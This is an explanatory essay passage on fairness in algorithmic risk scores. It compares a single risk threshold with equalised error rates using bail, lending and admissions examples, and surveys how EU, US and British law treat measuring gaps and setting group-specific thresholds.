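The court detains harmless defendants in group J two and a half times as often as those in group K, even though any two defendants with the same risk get the same decision. Whether the court holds both groups to the same standard depends on how it treats people at the margin, close to the threshold, but an error rate also counts people far from it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

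Given the court's threshold, the best way to equalise the false-positive rates is to release 80 of the high-risk defendants in group J and detain all 100 medium-risk defendants in group K. Both rates are then 0.16.

| | One risk threshold | Equal FPRs |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants detained | 600 | 620 |
| Violent crimes by released defendants, group J | 120 | 176 |
| Violent crimes by released defendants, group K | 110 | 70 |
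| Harmless defendants detained, group K | 60 | 120 |

The court detains more people, yet there is more violent crime. If most victims live near the offender, group J's neighbours suffer the extra crimes, while twice as many harmless people from group K are in jail.

In their 2017 paper on bail, Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove a general version of this. They value each detention at the person's risk minus a constant, c, which is the expected number of violent crimes a detention must prevent to be worthwhile. The total value is highest if the court detains exactly the people whose risk is at least c. If the court must equalise false-positive rates, the best rule has a separate risk threshold for each group, and in general those thresholds differ from c.

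Corbett-Davies and Goel used COMPAS data from Broward County to estimate how far the thresholds would differ. They assumed a threshold of 25%, which means society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime. Equal false-positive rates would require thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints the two figures the other way round, but its explanation, that white defendants would face too strict a threshold, fits only this order.) Under these thresholds, a white defendant with a 20% risk would be detained, while a Black defendant with a 30% risk would be released.

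A false-positive rate can also fall without helping anyone. Suppose the police start arresting people in group J for minor drug offences, and the court sees 1,000 more defendants, each with a 10% risk, and releases them all. Group J now has 1,500 harmless defendants instead of 600, so its FPR falls from 0.20 to 0.08, which closes the gap with group K.

Ideally, an investigator would check whether two groups face different standards by estimating each group's threshold directly. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, developed a method that estimates each group's threshold together with its distribution of risk. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that comparing how often searches succeed, a common test for bias, can be misleading.

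Allowing a small gap doesn't answer the objection. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the argument, extends the criticism to approximate equality. It also mentions a failed 2019 Idaho bill that would have required equal error rates in pretrial risk tools.

### When the score is less accurate for one group

The court in this example knows everyone's exact risk. A real court can only estimate risk from the information it has collected, which may be worse for one group.

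Suppose the court lacks the records to tell group J's high-risk defendants from its medium-risk ones. Of the 600 defendants in these two categories, 360 would commit a violent crime, so each gets an estimated risk of 60%. That is above the threshold, so the court detains them all. Group J's FPR doubles to 0.40. The score is still calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but the court jails 200 people in group J whom it would release if it knew as much about them as it knows about group K.

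Here the court is responsible for part of the gap and could reduce it with better records. The incentive that Hardt and colleagues described, to collect better data on a badly predicted group, makes most sense in this case.

Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a calibrated score can be discriminatory. They describe a bank that ignores income and credit history and judges applicants only by their postcode. If Black and white residents of each postcode default equally often, the score is calibrated, but the bank will refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas. They would fix this by using all the available information.

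Corbett-Davies and Goel deny that the false-positive rate (FPR) is a good way to detect poor information. If the court knew nothing about individuals in group J, it would give them all the group's average risk of 40% and release everyone, so the FPR would be zero. In Broward County, the risk estimates ranked defendants about equally well in both groups, although the FPR was much higher for Black defendants. The probability that a randomly chosen re-offender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-re-offender was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. When Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the scores of Black defendants, the two groups' FPRs became equal only once this probability had fallen to 0.57 for Black defendants, barely better than chance.

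An auditor checking whether a score is less informative for one group should therefore look at the ROC curves as well as the gaps at one threshold. The curves suggest that the lender needs better data on group B. A less informative score is a much weaker explanation for the gap in the Broward estimates.

### When risk reflects past injustice

In Broward County, the police re-arrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Some of that difference may come from unequal policing, which would make the risk estimates wrong. Even if the estimates were right, the difference in risk could be the result of poverty, segregation and earlier discrimination. A court that acts on it would then add jail time to those disadvantages.

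Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that past discrimination affects today's re-offending rates, but argue that this doesn't make an estimate of someone's current risk inaccurate, and that altering the estimate is unlikely to be the best remedy. They allow for exceptions. If detention does more damage in Black communities than in white ones, the threshold should differ by group. A bank might likewise set different lending standards to spread wealth more evenly in the long run.

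These concessions mean that even the critics don't think group thresholds are always unfair. But those thresholds would be based on an estimate of how detention or credit affects each group, so they wouldn't necessarily equalise error rates.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulation of college admissions. One million hypothetical applicants compete for 250,000 places, and the college wants both well-prepared students and more students from a disadvantaged group. One of the rules they test is a version of equalised odds based on what would happen to each applicant if admitted. Every policy that meets this rule is worse than some other policy on both goals. A college that cares about diversity would do better to pursue it directly, if the law allows.

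The replies therefore limit the objection but don't refute it. An error gap is legitimate grounds for complaint when the score is less informative about one group, when the labels are biased, or when the decision itself worsens a longstanding disadvantage. When none of these applies, closing the gap means treating people of equal risk differently for little benefit.

### Identical statistics, different verdicts

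Error rates alone can't show which of these situations applies. The numbers in Hardt and colleagues' two cases, the one with a stand-in for race and the one with only wealth, prove this. In lending terms, each case has two equal-sized groups, in which 88% and 12% of people repay.

- In the first, the most accurate score starts with the applicant's financial record, which tells repayers from defaulters equally well in both groups. It then adds 1 point for members of the first group and subtracts 1 for members of the second, using home language to tell them apart.
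- In the second, the most accurate score is simply the applicant's wealth, and the first group is richer.

Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that the scores of repayers and of defaulters in each group have exactly the same distribution in both scenarios. A score of zero means a 50% chance of repayment. If the lender approves everyone above zero, their formulas give these rates in either scenario:

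| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| FPR | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The correction is also the same. Taking 1 point from the first group and giving 1 point to the second gives both groups a TPR of 0.84 and an FPR of 0.16. This is equivalent to requiring an 88% chance of repayment from the first group and a 12% chance from the second.

In the first scenario, the correction means the lender stops using language as a stand-in for race and judges people by their financial records, which most people would call fair. In the second, the lender refuses some applicants with an 85% chance of repaying and accepts others with a 15% chance, purely because of their group. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination".

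Any test that uses only the group, the true label and the score must give the same result in both scenarios, whether it measures error rates, calibration or predictive value. Seeing the other features helps only if the auditor also knows what they mean or how they affect repayment. The result is also a problem for Corbett-Davies and Goel, because a lender that always used the most accurate score would count the applicant's language in the first scenario.

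### The same risk can need different cut-offs

Supporters of a single risk threshold sometimes want different score cut-offs for different groups. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 re-offended about as often as men with a score of 5. A court that wanted to detain men and women at the same level of risk would have to set the women's cut-off two points higher.

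The lender has the same problem. Its rule with the fewest mistakes sets a higher cut-off for group B, while its rule for equal opportunity sets a higher one for group A. Both rules use the applicant's group, so a law that forbids doing so restricts both.

Measuring the gaps between groups is usually the easiest use of group data to justify legally, followed by taking the gaps into account when choosing one shared threshold. Applying a different threshold to each group is the hardest to justify.

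### Measuring the gaps

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. At first, this exception covered only the providers (developers) of high-risk systems, which include most credit-scoring and hiring tools. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the changes entered into force on 27 July 2026.

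A bank that buys a credit-scoring system can therefore use data on ethnic origin to check the error rates itself, but only under strict conditions:

- The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must not be enough.
- The bank must pseudonymise the data, limit who can see it and keep it from other parties.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
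- It must record why it needed the data.

Sex and age are not special categories, so the ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

Article 4a gives users of high-risk systems, and providers and users of other systems, a permission but does not require them to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have that duty, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus postponed many of the high-risk obligations to 2027 and 2028. The permission already applies so that providers can prepare.

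American lenders often can't measure the gaps directly, because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars them from asking applicants about race or sex. Exceptions include mortgages, for which lenders must collect this information, and lenders' own tests of whether they comply with the law. Other lenders usually have to estimate applicants' groups, which introduces errors.

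In Great Britain, public bodies may have to investigate whether the software they use is biased. The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in the Bridges case that South Wales Police had breached this duty when it used live facial recognition, because the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased.

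The duty concerns how a public body makes its decisions, and it doesn't require equal error rates. A police force could in principle meet it while keeping a threshold that leaves a gap, if it had properly considered the gap and the alternatives. The duty doesn't normally cover private lenders, but the Equality Act's bans on discrimination still apply to them.

### Choosing one threshold for everyone

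A shared threshold applies the same rule to everyone, but it can still be unlawful if it harms one group without good reason. In the United States this is called disparate impact. The Supreme Court established the principle in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where a company required a high-school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded many Black employees and had little to do with how well people did the job.

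The Civil Rights Act of 1991 wrote disparate impact into employment law. An employer whose cut-off disproportionately excludes one group must show that the cut-off is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose if it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Courts usually compare selection rates in such cases, so a cut-off with equal error rates could still be challenged if base rates differ.

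Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact laws. An executive order can't repeal an Act of Congress, so employees can still sue under the 1991 Act, but they are much less likely to get help from the federal government.

The change has gone further in lending. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, published a rule that removes disparate impact from the regulation, effective 21 July 2026. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the consumer-law organisation NCLC, links the rule to the executive order and argues that it contradicts 50 years of consistent legal authority. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate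 Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not agree with the CFPB's reading of the Act. A lender that ignores its error gaps now faces less legal risk from the CFPB, but not necessarily from the courts or state law.

An employer that wants to take the gaps into account is legally much safer comparing possible cut-offs on past data before anyone applies than moving the cut-off after seeing who has passed. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had passed. To do so lawfully, the city needed strong evidence that using the results would have exposed it to a disparate-impact claim. The Court accepted, however, that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to every race while designing it.

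British and EU law have a similar concept, indirect discrimination. A shared threshold that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. It would be harder to defend if there were evidence that another threshold would work as well with smaller gaps.

### Applying a threshold to each group

In the United States, Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to "race norming", in which some employment agencies ranked candidates only against others of the same race. The ban has no exception for closing a gap in error rates, so it would rule out group thresholds, lotteries limited to one group, and adding points to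 one group's scores to make them more accurate. The Act doesn't define "employment related tests", so an employer might argue that an AI system's rating of a CV isn't one, but relying on that argument would be risky.

The result is much the same under credit law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, and Regulation B generally stops a lender from considering race or sex in a credit decision. Age is a partial exception, since a lender may use it in a statistically sound scoring system as long as age doesn't count against older applicants.

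The Act also allows special programmes for disadvantaged borrowers, but the 2026 rule bars or restricts those that select customers by characteristics such as race, sex or religion (Steptoe, *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*). The outright prohibitions apply to for-profit lenders, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

If groups A and B were racial groups, an ordinary American lender therefore couldn't use the rule with the fewest mistakes or the rule for equal opportunity. It could use the shared middle threshold and try to narrow the gaps with better data. If the lender used a prediction of each person's race instead of their recorded race, it might still violate the ban. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the law tends to treat a feature as a proxy for race if the decision maker intends it as a replacement.

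The Constitution sets the limits for American courts and other public bodies. Judges examine any official use of race very strictly, and in 2023 the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. Judges are somewhat more tolerant of distinctions based on sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a risk tool that took gender into account in sentencing, because this made the predictions more accurate. But the defendant had challenged the use of gender as a breach of due process, so the court didn't decide whether it violated equal protection.

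In the EU, Article 4a permits the use of data to detect and correct bias, but it doesn't exempt the resulting decisions from equality law, which generally forbids treating people less favourably because of their ethnic origin. Group thresholds are also hard to reconcile with the duty to delete the data once the bias is corrected, because the lender would need to know every new applicant's group for as long as it used the thresholds. Accurate statistics don't always justify different treatment either. In 2011 the EU's highest court struck down an exemption that had let insurers use such statistics to charge men and women different premiums.

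In Great Britain, refusing someone because of a stricter threshold for their race or sex would normally be direct discrimination, and a good motive does not justify it. The Equality Act permits some "positive action" to help disadvantaged groups if it is proportionate, and a lender or public body might try to defend a more lenient threshold on that basis. The public sector equality duty in section 149 would not justify that threshold by itself, because the duty doesn't permit conduct the Act otherwise prohibits.
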